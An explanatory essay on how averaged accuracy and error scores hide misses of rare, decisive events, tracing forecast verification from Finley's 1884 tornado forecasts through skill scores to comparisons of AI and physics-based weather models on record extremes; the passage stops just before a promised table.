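# How average accuracy scores hide errors on decisive yes-or-no outcomes in AI evaluation

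## The 1884 tornado forecasts and the table of hits, misses and false alarms

Forecast verification is the practice of comparing forecasts with what later happened. Meteorologists, and now developers of AI systems, use its scores to judge how well a system works, and many of those scores are averages over every case. A system can have a very good average and still fail in the few cases where somebody has to act, such as when a tornado arrives without a warning or a safety filter lets a harmful request through. Meteorologists were already arguing about this problem in 1884, over one man's tornado forecasts. Later writers set out those forecasts in the same table of counts that machine-learning researchers use for classifiers.

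### Finley's forecasts and the forecaster who always says no

Sergeant John Park Finley of the US Army Signal Corps began issuing experimental tornado forecasts in March 1884, for eighteen districts of the central and eastern United States. Murphy's history of the episode, *The Finley Affair* (1996), describes the procedure. Finley worked from surface weather maps drawn at 7 a.m. and 3 p.m. For each district he judged conditions favorable or unfavorable for tornadoes, usually over the next eight hours, though some of the May forecasts covered sixteen. "Favorable" counted as a forecast of a tornado and "unfavorable" as a forecast of none. A tornado forecast counted as correct only if the path of a funnel cloud lay clearly inside the district during those hours.

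By the end of May there were 2,803 forecasts. Finley reported them by month and district. The table below, which he never drew himself, pools them all.

| | Tornado occurred | No tornado occurred | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Forecast: tornado** | 28 hits (a) | 72 false alarms (b) | 100 |
| **Forecast: no tornado** | 23 misses (c) | 2,680 correct negatives (d) | 2,703 |
| **Total** | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 (n) |

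A hit is a "yes" followed by an event, and a false alarm is a "yes" followed by no event. A miss is a "no" followed by an event, and a correct negative is a "no" followed by no event. Machine-learning researchers call the table of these four outcomes a confusion matrix. In their terms, hits are true positives, false alarms are false positives, misses are false negatives, and correct negatives are true negatives (Pic, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Spatial Aggregation of ROC and Precision-Recall Curves*).

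Finley measured success by the share of all his forecasts, tornado or no tornado, that came true. His score was (28 + 2,680) / 2,803, or 96.6%. Meteorologists call this measure percent correct, and machine-learning researchers call it accuracy.

Two months after Finley's paper appeared, the geologist Grove Karl Gilbert replied in the same journal. Halbert (2021), in *Library Series*, reprints the main part of the reply. Gilbert objected that Finley had combined forecasts of a rare event with forecasts of a common one, as if the two were equally difficult. He argued that anyone could match or beat Finley "without any study of the meteorological record" by predicting no tornado for every district and every period. That rule is right in 2,752 of the 2,803 cases, or 98.2%.

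A letter to *Science* of 15 August 1884, signed only "G.", had already made the same point. Ebert and Milne (2022) quote it in *Methodological and conceptual challenges in rare and severe event forecast verification*: "An ignoramus in tornado studies can predict no tornadoes for a whole season" and still average 95%. Beh (2024), in *Looking Into the i of the Storm*, suspects that G. was Gilbert but found nothing in the literature to confirm it.

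Changing every one of Finley's forecasts to "no" turns 72 false alarms into correct negatives and 28 hits into misses, a net gain of 44 correct forecasts. The constant "no" is therefore more accurate whenever false alarms outnumber hits. On the counts that Murphy reprints, this was the case in March, in April and in the sixteen-hour forecasts for May. In the eight-hour forecasts for May, Finley had 8 hits and only 2 false alarms, and got 550 of 558 right where the constant "no" would have got 544. Gilbert's statement that the constant "no" would have been more accurate in every published period is therefore slightly too strong.

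Finley's forecasts were more useful than always forecasting no tornado, because his warnings carried information. A tornado followed 28% of his warnings and 0.9% of his forecasts of no tornado (23 of 2,703). Gilbert also thought the warnings were informative, and said that the work showed progress. Percent correct gives no credit for such information if it comes with too many false alarms. Ebert and Milne add that a score that rewards never warning is especially troubling for severe events, because failing to predict one is usually a far more serious error than a false alarm.

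### Five rates from four counts

Gilbert, the logician C. S. Peirce and the mathematician M. H. Doolittle each proposed a replacement for percent correct within six months. Their scores are easier to follow after some simpler quantities, each of which uses only one part of the table.

| Rate | Formula | Finley's value | Machine-learning name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | (a + c) / n | 51 / 2,803 = 1.8% | prevalence |
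| Hit rate | a / (a + c) | 28 / 51 = 55% | recall, sensitivity, true positive rate |
| False alarm rate | b / (b + d) | 72 / 2,752 = 2.6% | false positive rate |
| False alarm ratio | b / (a + b) | 72 / 100 = 72% | one minus precision |
| Frequency bias | (a + b) / (a + c) | 100 / 51 = 1.96 | none in common use |

The base rate is the share of cases in which the event occurs. It depends on the weather and the districts, not the forecaster. The hit rate is the share of events that the forecaster correctly forecast, here a little over half. Frequency bias is the number of events forecast divided by the number observed, so a value below 1 would have meant too few warnings. Finley predicted tornadoes about twice as often as they occurred, according to CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a teaching page from an Australian research center. Such overforecasting is common with rare and severe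 events. Murphy, whom Ebert and Milne quote on this, attributed it to the widespread belief that a miss is worse than a false alarm.

With these rates it is possible to see exactly why percent correct behaved so badly. It is a weighted average of two success rates, the hit rate on tornado cases and the share of correct negatives among the quiet ones, and the weights are the base rate and its complement:

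percent correct = 0.018 × 55% + 0.982 × 97.4% = 96.6%.

Catching every tornado instead of none would have added only 1.8 percentage points to Finley's accuracy score. With the same number of false alarms, catching all 51 would have raised the score from 96.6% to 97.4%, and catching none would have lowered it to 95.6%. A modest change in the number of false alarms can affect the score more than that.

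The monthly figures include a real example of this. Finley's April forecasts were 98.2% correct and his eight-hour forecasts in May were 98.6% correct. In April he predicted 11 of 14 tornadoes, with 14 false alarms, while in May he predicted 8 of 14, with 2 false alarms. Someone deciding whether to rely on the warnings would want to know both counts, which percent correct doesn't show, and might reasonably prefer April.

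The false alarm rate and the false alarm ratio are easy to confuse, and for Finley they are 2.6% and 72%. Both describe the same 72 false alarms. The rate divides them by all the quiet cases, and so tells us how often a district with no tornado received a warning anyway. The ratio divides them by the warnings, and so tells us how often a person who heard a warning would have waited for nothing. They differ so much because quiet cases outnumbered tornadoes 54 to 1, so that even a small fraction of the quiet cases outnumbers the hits. Pic and colleagues give the general relation. Writing p for the base rate, H for the hit rate and F for the false alarm rate,

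precision = pH / (pH + (1 − p)F).

With Finley's numbers, this means 28% of his warnings were right. If tornadoes had struck in 20% of cases, the same hit rate and false alarm rate would have made 84% of his warnings right. We therefore can't tell from a low false alarm rate whether most warnings are right without knowing the base rate. This matters for any system that screens many harmless cases to find a few dangerous ones.

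Papers sometimes use the same term for different scores, so a reader needs the formula to know which score a table reports. Pic and colleagues abbreviate the false alarm rate as FAR, while *A machine-learning approach to thunderstorm forecasting through post-processing of simulation data* (2023) uses FAR for the false alarm ratio. "Hit rate" is also ambiguous, since Ebert and Milne list it among the names in use for percent correct.

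None of the rates is enough on its own, either. The thunderstorm paper gives the example of predicting a thunderstorm on every occasion, which produces perfect recall, so a hit rate needs to be reported with a measure of false alarms. The false alarm rate is also inadequate alone, because never predicting a thunderstorm brings it to zero.

Forecasts of major solar flares are a close modern parallel to Finley's tornado forecasts. Between 2001 and 2010, the Max Millennium program issued watches for days on which it expected a major flare. *Performance of Major Flare Watches from the Max Millennium Program (2001-2010)* (2015) reports that the watches were 93.8% correct, in a period when 97.8% of days had no major flare. Of the 220 daily watches, 179 were false alarms and 41 were hits. There were 74 flare days, so the hit rate was 55%, the same as Finley's to the nearest percentage point, and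 the frequency bias was almost 3.

All these figures also depend on how tornadoes and districts are counted. Finley admitted that his 800 or more reporting stations were too few to cover the districts. If a tornado went unreported, the table would show a hit as a false alarm, or a miss as a correct negative. Hazen, in *Verification of Tornado Predictions* (1887), complained about the district lines, because a tornado five miles outside the district with the warning would count twice against the forecaster, as a false alarm in one district and a miss in the other. The number of correct negatives is the most arbitrary count. Splitting a few districts that never had tornadoes in two would have given Finley more correct negatives, and a higher percent correct, without any more skill.

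### From a number to a yes or no

Finley's forecasts were directly yes or no. Most modern systems, whether they forecast weather or screen text, produce a number. A person or a rule then converts it to a yes or no using a threshold, the value at which a number becomes a yes.

Pic and colleagues distinguish two thresholds. The target threshold defines the event. MeteoSwiss, the Swiss weather service, bases its heat warning levels on daily mean temperatures above 25°C and 27°C for three days in a row, which turns temperature, a continuous quantity, into an event that either occurs or does not. The decision threshold is how high the predicted number must be before the forecaster issues a warning. The two can differ. A forecaster whose model predicts temperatures that are too low might warn at a predicted 24°C for an event that begins at 25°C. Lowering the decision threshold adds warnings, so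 the hit rate and the false alarm rate each rise or stay the same. The same model can therefore produce different tables of hits, misses and false alarms, depending on the decision threshold.

The same applies to probability forecasts. *A Machine Learning Tutorial for Operational Meteorology, Part I* (2022) assumes a threshold of 50% when it calculates accuracy, then varies the threshold from 0% to 100%. The 50% default is a poor choice for rare events, as Finley's data show. Tornadoes followed 28% of his hundred warnings and occurred in 0.9% of the other cases. If a forecaster had given those frequencies as probabilities, any threshold between them, such as 10%, would reproduce Finley's table. A 50% threshold would produce no warnings, even though the probabilities contain all the information in Finley's warnings. The result would be the ignoramus's forecast, which is 98.2% correct.

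One can also score the numbers directly, without any decision threshold. Continuous scores grow with the size of the error, and three of them recur throughout weather forecasting and AI evaluation:

- **Mean absolute error** is the average distance between forecast and observation, ignoring the direction of the miss.
- **Mean squared error** is the average of the squared distances, so that an error of 4 degrees counts sixteen times as much as an error of 1 degree.
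- **The Brier score** is the mean squared error of a probability forecast, with the outcome set to 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not.

Lower scores are better. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) proposed a score that added up the errors for "rain" and "no rain" separately and so ran from 0 to 2. The usual version today runs from 0 to 1. If a forecaster states only 0% or 100%, this Brier score is the share of forecasts that were wrong. Finley then scores 0.034 and the constant "no" scores 0.018, so Gilbert's objection still applies. The imaginary forecaster with the 28% and 0.9% probabilities scores 0.015, which correctly ranks that forecaster ahead of the constant "no", but by only 0.003.

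A continuous score and a yes-or-no table can lead to different assessments of the same forecasts. JWGFVR's *Forecast verification*, the reference page of a World Meteorological Organization working group, lists ten daily temperature forecasts with a mean absolute error of 2.8 degrees and a mean squared error of 10. Nine of the ten days stayed above freezing. On the other day, the forecast was 5°C and the observed temperature was −1°C. For a road crew that salts when it expects frost, with a threshold of 0°C, the forecasts are nine correct negatives and one miss, which makes them 90% correct with a hit rate of zero.

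Frost is the decisive outcome here, meaning the one an action depends on, and neither the 2.8 degrees nor the 90% shows that the forecasts missed the only frost. How does an average hide such errors, and how bad can they get before the average changes? Forecasters have spent more than a century devising fixes. What does each fix reward, and what new faults does it introduce?

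## How averaging continuous errors hides missed events

A reader can spot a missed frost in a list of ten temperature forecasts, but with a thousand cases, or a hundred million, people look at the average error instead. That average can stay low while a system misses every event that calls for action, and such a system can even score better than one that catches those events.

### Dilution

Suppose two systems each rate the risk of the same 1,000 requests on a scale from 0 to 10, and a moderator acts on every rating of 7 or more. Ten requests are dangerous, with a true rating of 8. The other 990 have true ratings of 6 or less. System A rates all 990 exactly right but rates the ten dangerous requests as 5. System B is off by one point on every request, but its errors never move a rating across the moderator's threshold. For example, it rates a 6 as 5 and an 8 as 9.

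| | Mean absolute error | Mean squared error | Dangerous requests missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **System A** | 0.03 | 0.09 | 10 of 10 | 0 |
| **System B** | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 of 10 | 0 |

A's mean absolute error is about 33 times smaller than B's, but A is useless to the moderator, who would make the right decision every time using B.

As with percent correct for Finley's tornadoes, the base rate sets the weights in the average:

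mean error = 0.01 × (error on dangerous requests) + 0.99 × (error on the rest).

A three-point error on every dangerous request therefore adds only 0.03 to the total. A third system that rated all ten correctly but was off by 0.04 points on the harmless requests would rank below A.

Squaring the errors gives large ones more weight, but at this base rate not enough to put B ahead of A. If A had rated all ten dangerous requests as 0, the worst error the scale allows, its mean squared error would have been 0.64, which is still better than B's.

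### The pull to the mean

A's misses in the first example were mistakes, but even a forecaster who makes no mistakes can miss every event if the score is an average of squared errors.

Suppose a day has a 20% chance of 50 mm of rain and an 80% chance of 5 mm, and a flood service issues a warning if the forecast is 25 mm or more. The forecaster knows these chances exactly but has to forecast a single amount. The table shows the expected error for four possible forecasts.

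| Forecast | Expected squared error | Expected absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 5 mm | 405 | 9.0 |
| 14 mm | **324** | 14.4 |
| 25 mm | 445 | 21.0 |
| 50 mm | 1,620 | 36.0 |

Squared error is lowest for a forecast of 14 mm, the mean of the distribution (0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 5), even though the actual rainfall will be either 50 mm or 5 mm. Over 100 such days, heavy rain comes about 20 times and the service never issues a warning. The forecasts are still unbiased in the usual sense, because they are 36 mm too low on the 20 days with heavy rain and 9 mm too high on the other 80, and these errors cancel exactly. The best forecast under squared error reaches 25 mm only when the chance of heavy rain is at least 44%. That figure follows from the two rainfall amounts and the choice of score, not from a decision about how much risk justifies a flood warning.

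Absolute error is no better here. Forecasting the median gives the lowest expected absolute error, so the best-scoring forecast stays at 5 mm until heavy rain becomes more likely than not.

*Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) shows how badly an average error score can mislead someone comparing forecasters. In a simulation of 100,000 daily forecasts of a volatile asset price, a "statistician" knows how the prices arise and always forecasts the true mean, while a "pessimist" forecasts 0.05 every day. The pessimist has the lower mean absolute error, 0.96 against 0.97, because most prices are low and the median lies well below the mean. The statistician has the lower mean squared error, 5.07 against 7.61. Gneiting concludes that scoring such forecasts is meaningful only if the evaluator either announces the score in advance or asks for a specific quantity, such as the mean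 or the 90th percentile.

This matters more for AI systems than for human forecasters, because developers often use the same kind of score to train the system. Many AI weather models are deterministic, meaning that they produce one value for each place and time, and their developers train them to minimize mean squared error. Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*, give a short proof that such training favors forecasts that vary too little. Let the weather vary around its average with a standard deviation of 1, let the forecast vary with a standard deviation of s, and let r be the correlation between them. Then

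expected squared error = s² + 1 − 2sr,

which is lowest when s = r. Only a perfect forecast should vary as much as the weather does. At a correlation of 0.6, the model lowers its error from 0.80 to 0.64 by shrinking all its departures from average to 60% of their natural size.

Shrinking the forecast's standard deviation to 60% of the weather's reduces warnings by much more than 40%. If both follow a normal distribution, the weather is more than two standard deviations above its mean in 2.3% of cases. The shrunken forecast exceeds that level in about 0.04% of cases, so it predicts roughly one event for every 50 that occur. It still has the lowest squared error possible for its correlation with the weather.

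Meteorologists call a spatial version of this effect the double penalty. If a model predicts a storm of the right strength in the wrong place, squared error counts the mistake twice, once where the storm was and once where the model put it. If the model predicts no storm, squared error counts the mistake only once. Subich and colleagues changed the training score of GraphCast, Google DeepMind's weather model, to treat errors of strength separately from errors of position, and trained the model a little further. Its forecasts then kept realistic detail down to a scale of 160 km, compared with 1,250 km before, and predicted tropical cyclone strength and extreme surface winds better. At least some of the original weakness on extremes therefore came from the training score rather than from a limit on what the network could learn.

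### Small stakes in probability scores

A forecaster who could state "a 20% chance of 50 mm" would avoid the pull toward the mean, because the flood service could decide whether 20% was high enough to act on. But probabilities also have to be scored, and when events are rare, a forecaster gains very little under the usual score by recognizing them.

Suppose an event occurs in 0.1% of cases. One forecaster knows only this base rate and gives a probability of 0.1% every time. The other gives 95% before every event and 5% before every non-event. The second forecaster separates the two perfectly: with any threshold between 5% and 95%, a user would catch every event and have no false alarms. The Brier scores are

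- **always 0.1%:** 0.001 × 0.999² + 0.999 × 0.001² ≈ 0.0010
- **95% or 5%:** 0.05² = 0.0025

The forecaster who knows nothing about individual cases scores better by a factor of 2.5. The second forecaster's squared errors add up to 250 over 100,000 cases. The 100 events contribute 0.25, and the rest comes from giving each of the 99,900 non-events a 5% probability.

The Brier score penalizes the second forecaster for a real fault. Taken at face value, its probabilities imply about 5,090 events when only 100 occurred, and someone who relied on them to plan staffing or insurance would lose money. But the fault is easy to correct, because relabeling 5% as 0% and 95% as 100% would make the forecasts perfect. No relabeling could help the forecaster who always gives the same number. The ranking also depends on a detail that few users would care about. The second forecaster would score better than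 the constant one if it gave non-events 3%, but worse if it gave them 4%.

For an event this rare, the Brier scores of an uninformative forecast and a perfect one differ by only 0.001, because the score counts all thresholds from 0% to 100% equally and few of them matter. Two systems could catch very different numbers of events and still have the same score in a table with two decimal places.

Real forecasts can show the same imbalance. In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) tested AI systems that produce an ensemble, a set of many forecasts used to estimate probabilities. They used a continuous score restricted to temperatures beyond the old local record. On two-day forecasts for 2022, Google's WeatherNext 2 scored 20.8% better on heat than the physics-based ensemble of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). About 99% of that improvement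 came from cases in which no record fell. When a record did fall, the two systems scored almost the same. For the other three AI systems, a little over half of the gain came from cases without a record. Giving low probabilities to things that do not happen is a real skill, as Van Velthoven and colleagues point out, but it is different from predicting the records better.

### Record-breaking heat, cold and wind

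*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) reports the most prominent case of a good average score alongside poor results on extremes. It compares three deterministic AI models (GraphCast, Huawei's Pangu-Weather and the Shanghai model Fuxi) with HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast. It also tests the operational versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather.

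Zhang and colleagues took their records from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather on a global grid. For each grid cell on land outside the Antarctic, and for each calendar month, they found the highest temperature, lowest temperature and highest wind speed between 1979 and 2017, the period that supplied most of the models' training data. Anything beyond those values in the test years, 2018 and 2020, counted as a record. In 2020 there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. The heat records made up only about 0.09% of cases, because the data covered 244,450 grid cells at two times a day.

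Over all cases, GraphCast and Fuxi had lower temperature errors than HRES at most lead times (the time between issuing a forecast and the moment it describes), and all three AI models had lower wind errors at nearly all lead times. On the records alone, however, HRES had lower errors than every AI model for heat, cold and wind at almost all lead times. Its advantage was largest in forecasts for the next few days, when people would be acting on a warning. The AI models also predicted too few records, so they had low hit rates.

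Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the comparison for 2020 on a coarser grid, and their wind results show how the average hides the problem. The table gives their results for two-day forecasts, scored against ERA5. The error is the root mean squared error in meters per second. The frequency bias is calculated from their hit rates and false alarm ratios.

| Model | Error, all cases | Error, wind records | Hit rate | False alarm ratio | Frequency bias |
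|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 0.647 | 1.350 | 43% | 75% | 1.71 |
| GraphCast | 0.586 | 1.588 | 22% | 38% | 0.36 |
| Pangu-Weather | 0.629 | 1.597 | 22% | 50% | 0.43 |
| Fuxi | 0.568 | 1.501 | 24% | 31% | 0.35 |

Fuxi has the best average but misses three in four wind records. HRES catches the most records despite having the worst average, though three-quarters of its record forecasts are false alarms. A user who cared mainly about missed storms would choose HRES, and one who could not tolerate many false alarms would choose Fuxi, but neither could make that choice from the averages in the first column.

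Wind records made up 2,676 of the 4,649,708 cases, or 0.06%. If GraphCast had predicted every one of them perfectly, its overall error would have fallen from 0.586 to roughly 0.585.

*Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found even more misses in a later test, which used forecasts for 2022 made up to ten days ahead and included a newer AI model, Aurora. HRES missed 62% of wind records, and the three AI models missed between 90% and 96%.

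Zhang and colleagues found that the more a record exceeded the old one, the more the AI models underestimated it, and this result attracted the most attention. The error grew almost linearly with the margin. HRES underestimated heat and wind records only slightly, and its error on cold records hardly changed with the margin. Zhang and colleagues write that the AI models behave as if their forecasts had a soft cap near the most extreme value in the training data. They conclude that the models have a structural problem with predicting outside the range of their training data, whereas physical equations still apply in conditions nobody has seen before.

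The evidence for missed records is stronger than the evidence for this explanation. Van Velthoven and colleagues point out that an ideal forecast of the mean would also produce underestimation that grows with the margin. Suppose tomorrow's temperature will be 38, 40, 42 or 44°C, each equally likely, so that the mean is 41°C. The outcomes above 39°C average 42°C, so the forecast is 1 degree too low for them. It is 2 degrees too low for those above 41°C and 3 degrees too low for those above 43°C. Selecting hotter and hotter outcomes is enough to produce the straight line, even though the forecast has no cap and stays at 41°C.

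The pull to the mean also affects the comparison with HRES. A model trained on squared error estimates the average of the possible outcomes, while HRES follows one physically possible course of the weather, including its peaks. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, argue that these are different kinds of forecast and that a fair test should compare ensembles with ensembles. In their test on heat in 2022, between 39% and 45% of the records, depending on lead time, were hotter than every member of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. The range was 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11% to 21% for WeatherGen, another AI ensemble. A routine statistical correction lowered the physics-based ensemble's range to 9% to 16%, but that ensemble still scored worse than the AI ensembles across the whole range of extreme temperatures.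 The AI ensembles gave better warnings of record heat despite any difficulty the deterministic models have with extrapolation.

The choice of reference data also affects the comparison, particularly for temperature. Zhang and colleagues followed standard practice by scoring the main AI models against ERA5 and HRES against ECMWF's own analysis of the weather. When Van Velthoven and colleagues scored GraphCast and HRES on the same heat records, GraphCast had the smaller error against ERA5 (1.42 degrees versus 2.27), and HRES had the smaller error against ECMWF's analysis (0.87 versus 1.40). HRES still had the smaller error when Zhang and colleagues scored it and the operational AI models against common reference data, but that reference was ECMWF's analysis. For wind records, Van Velthoven and colleagues found that HRES had the smaller error with either reference, so the finding is firmest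 for wind.

Zhang and colleagues also accept that scoring only the records that occurred favors models that predict too many, so they also report other measures. Despite these objections, the overall average is still a poor guide to extremes, because the deterministic models missed most of the wind records and their average errors did not show this.

Tandon (2026), in *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts*, quotes the climate scientist Erich Fischer, who co-wrote the study, calling the result a "warning shot" against replacing physics-based models too quickly. Leonardo Olivetti, a researcher outside the study, told Tandon that the three AI models belong to an "older generation". Both comments are fair. The newer ensembles have weakened the case against AI forecasts of extreme heat, but a weather service that chose a deterministic model by its average error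 would still have ended up with one that underpredicts extremes.

### Benchmarks built around events

To address this, newer benchmarks select events first, then choose measurements suited to each kind. McGovern, Mandelbaum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Extreme Weather Bench* that the usual global error rewards smooth forecasts and obscures individual events by averaging over the whole planet. Their benchmark includes heat waves, major freezes, severe thunderstorm outbreaks, tropical cyclones and atmospheric rivers (long bands of very moist air) from 2020 to 2024. Where possible, it compares forecasts with direct observations such as weather station readings and storm reports.

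For a heat wave, the benchmark measures how many days ahead a model first predicts the event and the model's error in the highest temperature. It also measures the error on the warmest night, because people die when they cannot cool down after dark. The forecast peak can come up to 24 hours early or late without penalty, which reduces the double penalty for timing errors. For cyclones, the measurements include the place, time and strength of landfall.

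A test set containing only extreme events would favor models that always predict extremes, so McGovern and colleagues add "marginal" cases for heat, cold and thunderstorms. The marginal temperature cases are large regions where temperatures stayed within their normal range for at least five days. The marginal thunderstorm cases are days with no tornado reports and fewer than ten hail reports.

In the 2021 Pacific Northwest heat wave, all the AI models looked good by root mean squared error alone. But only AIFS, ECMWF's AI model, beat HRES at every lead time on the event's highest temperature, and none of the AI models did on the overnight temperature. They all outperformed HRES on the marginal temperature cases, however. For thunderstorms, the AI models predicted too much severe weather on marginal days. A single global error score would have combined these opposite faults into one number.

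Extreme Weather Bench still measures temperature by mean error, now averaged over a region and an event. If a city opens cooling centers at 40°C and the day reaches 41°C, forecasts of 39°C and 43°C both have an error of 2 degrees, but only the 43°C forecast would have led the city to open them. The benchmark also defines a heat wave fairly mildly, as at least three days above the 85th percentile for the place and time of year, which can fall well short of a record. McGovern and colleagues want broad evaluation over a large test set to continue alongside the case studies.

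### What the average measures well

One good reason to keep the overall error is that it uses far more data. In the 2022 test by Van Velthoven and colleagues, 5,129 cases broke the old heat record, but only 28 broke it by more than two standard deviations of the local yearly extremes. Several of those 28 may have been neighboring grid cells in the same heat wave. One more hot week could change a ranking based on them, while the overall error uses about 4.8 million cases. Developers will often learn more from the overall error when they want to know whether a small change to a model helped.

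The average is also useful when people's thresholds differ or are unknown. In the example of the 1,000 risk ratings, when system A rates a true 8 as 5, the decision is wrong only for people who act at 6, 7 or 8. The size of the error, three points, equals the number of thresholds at which the decision is wrong. Mean absolute error therefore counts wrong decisions across all possible thresholds and gives each threshold equal weight. System A causes ten wrong decisions at each of three thresholds. System B causes none at 7, but it causes 990 in total at thresholds 1 to 6, an average of 165 per threshold. A company that sold ratings to many customers with different thresholds would be right to prefer A, although the moderator who acts at 7 would be right to prefer B.

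Some users have no threshold because their costs depend on the amount of rain. Over the 100 rainy days, the forecast of 14 mm a day adds up to 1,400 mm, the same total as 20 days of 50 mm and 80 days of 5 mm. That makes it an excellent forecast for a reservoir manager planning the season's storage, but the flood service, using the same numbers, would have issued no warning on any of the 20 days that needed one.

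## Threat scores and the correction for chance

Counting hits and misses would be enough to reveal the flood service's problem. Comparing two services is harder, because one may have more hits and the other fewer false alarms. Gilbert, Peirce and Doolittle proposed replacing percent correct with scores that each combine the counts into one number. The table shows these scores, and one now named after Heidke, for Finley's tornado forecasts, which had 28 hits (a), 72 false alarms (b), 23 misses (c) and 2,680 correct negatives (d). The number of hits expected by chance (e) is 1.82.

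| Score | Formula | Finley's value | Also called |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat score | a / (a + b + c) | 0.228 | critical success index, Jaccard index |
| Gilbert skill score | (a − e) / (a + b + c − e) | 0.216 | equitable threat score |
| Peirce skill score | a / (a + c) − b / (b + d) | 0.523 | true skill statistic, Youden's J |
| Heidke skill score | 2(ad − bc) / [(a + b)(b + d) + (a + c)(c + d)] | 0.355 | Cohen's kappa |
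| Doolittle's product | (ad − bc)² / [(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)] | 0.142 | squared Matthews correlation coefficient |

A perfect forecaster scores 1 on all five measures. Always forecasting "no", which beat Finley on percent correct, scores 0 on four of them. The fifth, Doolittle's product, is undefined when there are no warnings. Finley's five values are on different scales, so 0.523 on one measure does not indicate better performance than 0.228 on another. It matters more whether the measures would lead someone to choose different systems.

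### The threat score and F1

Gilbert first tried leaving out the correct negatives. On 123 occasions, Finley forecast a tornado, one occurred, or both. He correctly forecast a tornado on 28 of them, which gives a threat score of 28 / 123, or 0.228. Murphy says meteorologists reinvented this score twice, as the "threat score" in 1949 and as the "critical success index" in 1975.

Machine-learning researchers more often report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and the hit rate:

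F1 = 2a / (2a + b + c).

For Finley this is 56 / 151, or 0.371. The denominator is a plus (a + b + c), so dividing top and bottom by (a + b + c) gives

F1 = 2T / (1 + T),

where T is the threat score. F1 rises whenever T rises, so the two scores always rank systems in the same order on a given data set, and a paper that reports both adds nothing by doing so. They can disagree once someone averages them over several data sets. A system with threat scores of 0 and 0.60 has a better average than one with 0.29 and 0.29, but its average F1 is worse, 0.375 against 0.45.

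Ebert and Milne quote the computer scientist David Powers as saying it has become virtually impossible to publish work on information retrieval or language processing without F1. Gilbert's own objection to the threat score therefore applies to much AI research.

### Hits expected by chance

Gilbert wrote that the threat score "falls far short of a just measure of success", because its value depends on how common the event is. If we treat "no tornado" as the event, the same formula gives Finley's forecasts a score of 0.966. Gilbert wanted to subtract the hits a forecaster would get by chance.

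Tornadoes occurred in (a + c) / n of the cases. If someone scattered Finley's a + b warnings at random, each would have that chance of being right, so the expected number of hits is

e = (a + b)(a + c) / n = 100 × 51 / 2,803 = 1.82.

Finley had 28 hits, about 15 times the 1.82 expected by chance. Subtracting 1.82 from the threat score's numerator and denominator gives the Gilbert skill score, 26.18 / 121.18 = 0.216. The score is the same for Finley's "no tornado" forecasts, because the number of correct negatives also exceeds its chance value by 26.18. The names are confusing too, since *Use of the "Odds Ratio" for Diagnosing Forecast Skill* (Stephenson, 2000) uses "Gilbert skill score" for the uncorrected threat score.

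The correction hardly changes Finley's score because few forecasts of rare events are right by chance, but it can be large for common events. Murphy reproduces a table of forecasts made at Blue Hill Observatory in Massachusetts in early 1889, when the weather was fair in 103 of 154 cases. The observatory forecast fair weather 99 times and was right 85 times, for a threat score of 0.73. But 99 random forecasts of fair weather would have been right about 66 times, so the Gilbert skill score is only 0.37. The observatory's threat score was more than three times Finley's, and much of that gap came from how often the weather was fair.

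### Peirce, Heidke and Doolittle

Peirce imagined that an infallible forecaster makes a fraction i of the forecasts and that someone guessing at random makes the rest. The infallible forecaster catches every tornado and raises no false alarms. The guesser says "tornado" with the same probability, q, whether or not one is coming. Together they would have

hit rate = i + (1 − i)q

false alarm rate = (1 − i)q.

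Subtracting the false alarm rate from the hit rate leaves i, so Peirce's score for Finley is 0.549 − 0.026 = 0.523. We would expect Finley's record if the infallible forecaster had handled 52% of the cases and the guesser had handled the rest, saying "tornado" 5.5% of the time.

The Heidke skill score applies the correction for chance to percent correct. Finley was right 2,708 times, counting both hits and correct negatives. Random forecasts with the same number of warnings would have been right 2,655.64 times on average. Finley therefore gained 52.36 correct forecasts over chance out of a possible 147.36, for a score of 0.355. Researchers use the same formula, under the name Cohen's kappa, to measure how far two raters agree beyond chance. For yes-or-no forecasts, the two sets of ratings are the forecasts and the observed outcomes.

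Heidke published the score in 1926, but Doolittle had derived it in 1888 and dismissed it. He thought that averaging the success of two such different kinds of forecast was a mistake, and that correcting such averages for chance "merely renders their worthlessness less apparent".

If G is the Gilbert skill score, the Heidke score (kappa) is 2G / (1 + G), the same formula that converts the threat score to F1. The Gilbert and Heidke scores therefore rank systems identically on any one data set, as the threat score and F1 do. An evaluation that reports all four scores gives only two distinct rankings.

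Doolittle preferred a score from 1884 that multiplies two factors. The first is Peirce's score, which is 0.523 for Finley. The second, which meteorologists now call the Clayton skill score, is the share of warnings that were followed by a tornado minus the share of forecasts of no tornado that were, or 0.280 − 0.009 = 0.271. The product is 0.142. A forecaster who is wrong every time gets the same score of 1 as a perfect forecaster, because both factors are then −1, and Murphy says Doolittle noticed this fault. The Matthews correlation coefficient, familiar in machine learning, is the square root of Doolittle's product, made negative when both factors are negative. It is 0.377 for Finley.

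### What leaving out correct negatives changes

The threat score and F1 ignore correct negatives, so dividing the quiet districts more finely does not change either score. Some tasks have no definite number of correct negatives. A program that marks personal names in a text, for example, has hits, misses and false alarms, but nobody can say how many phrases it correctly left unmarked. Ebert and Milne cite the statistician Ian Jolliffe, who defends F1 when correct negatives are unknown, hard to define or so numerous that they overwhelm the other counts.

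The threat score still depends on the rule for matching forecasts to events. According to Murphy, a writer named Curtis calculated a threat score of 0.21 for Finley's forecasts for June 1885. The score rose to 0.40 when Curtis included adjacent districts in both the forecasts and the observations.

A score that leaves out correct negatives can't show whether the forecaster did better than chance. The next table keeps Finley's 28 hits, 72 false alarms and 23 misses and changes only the number of correct negatives.

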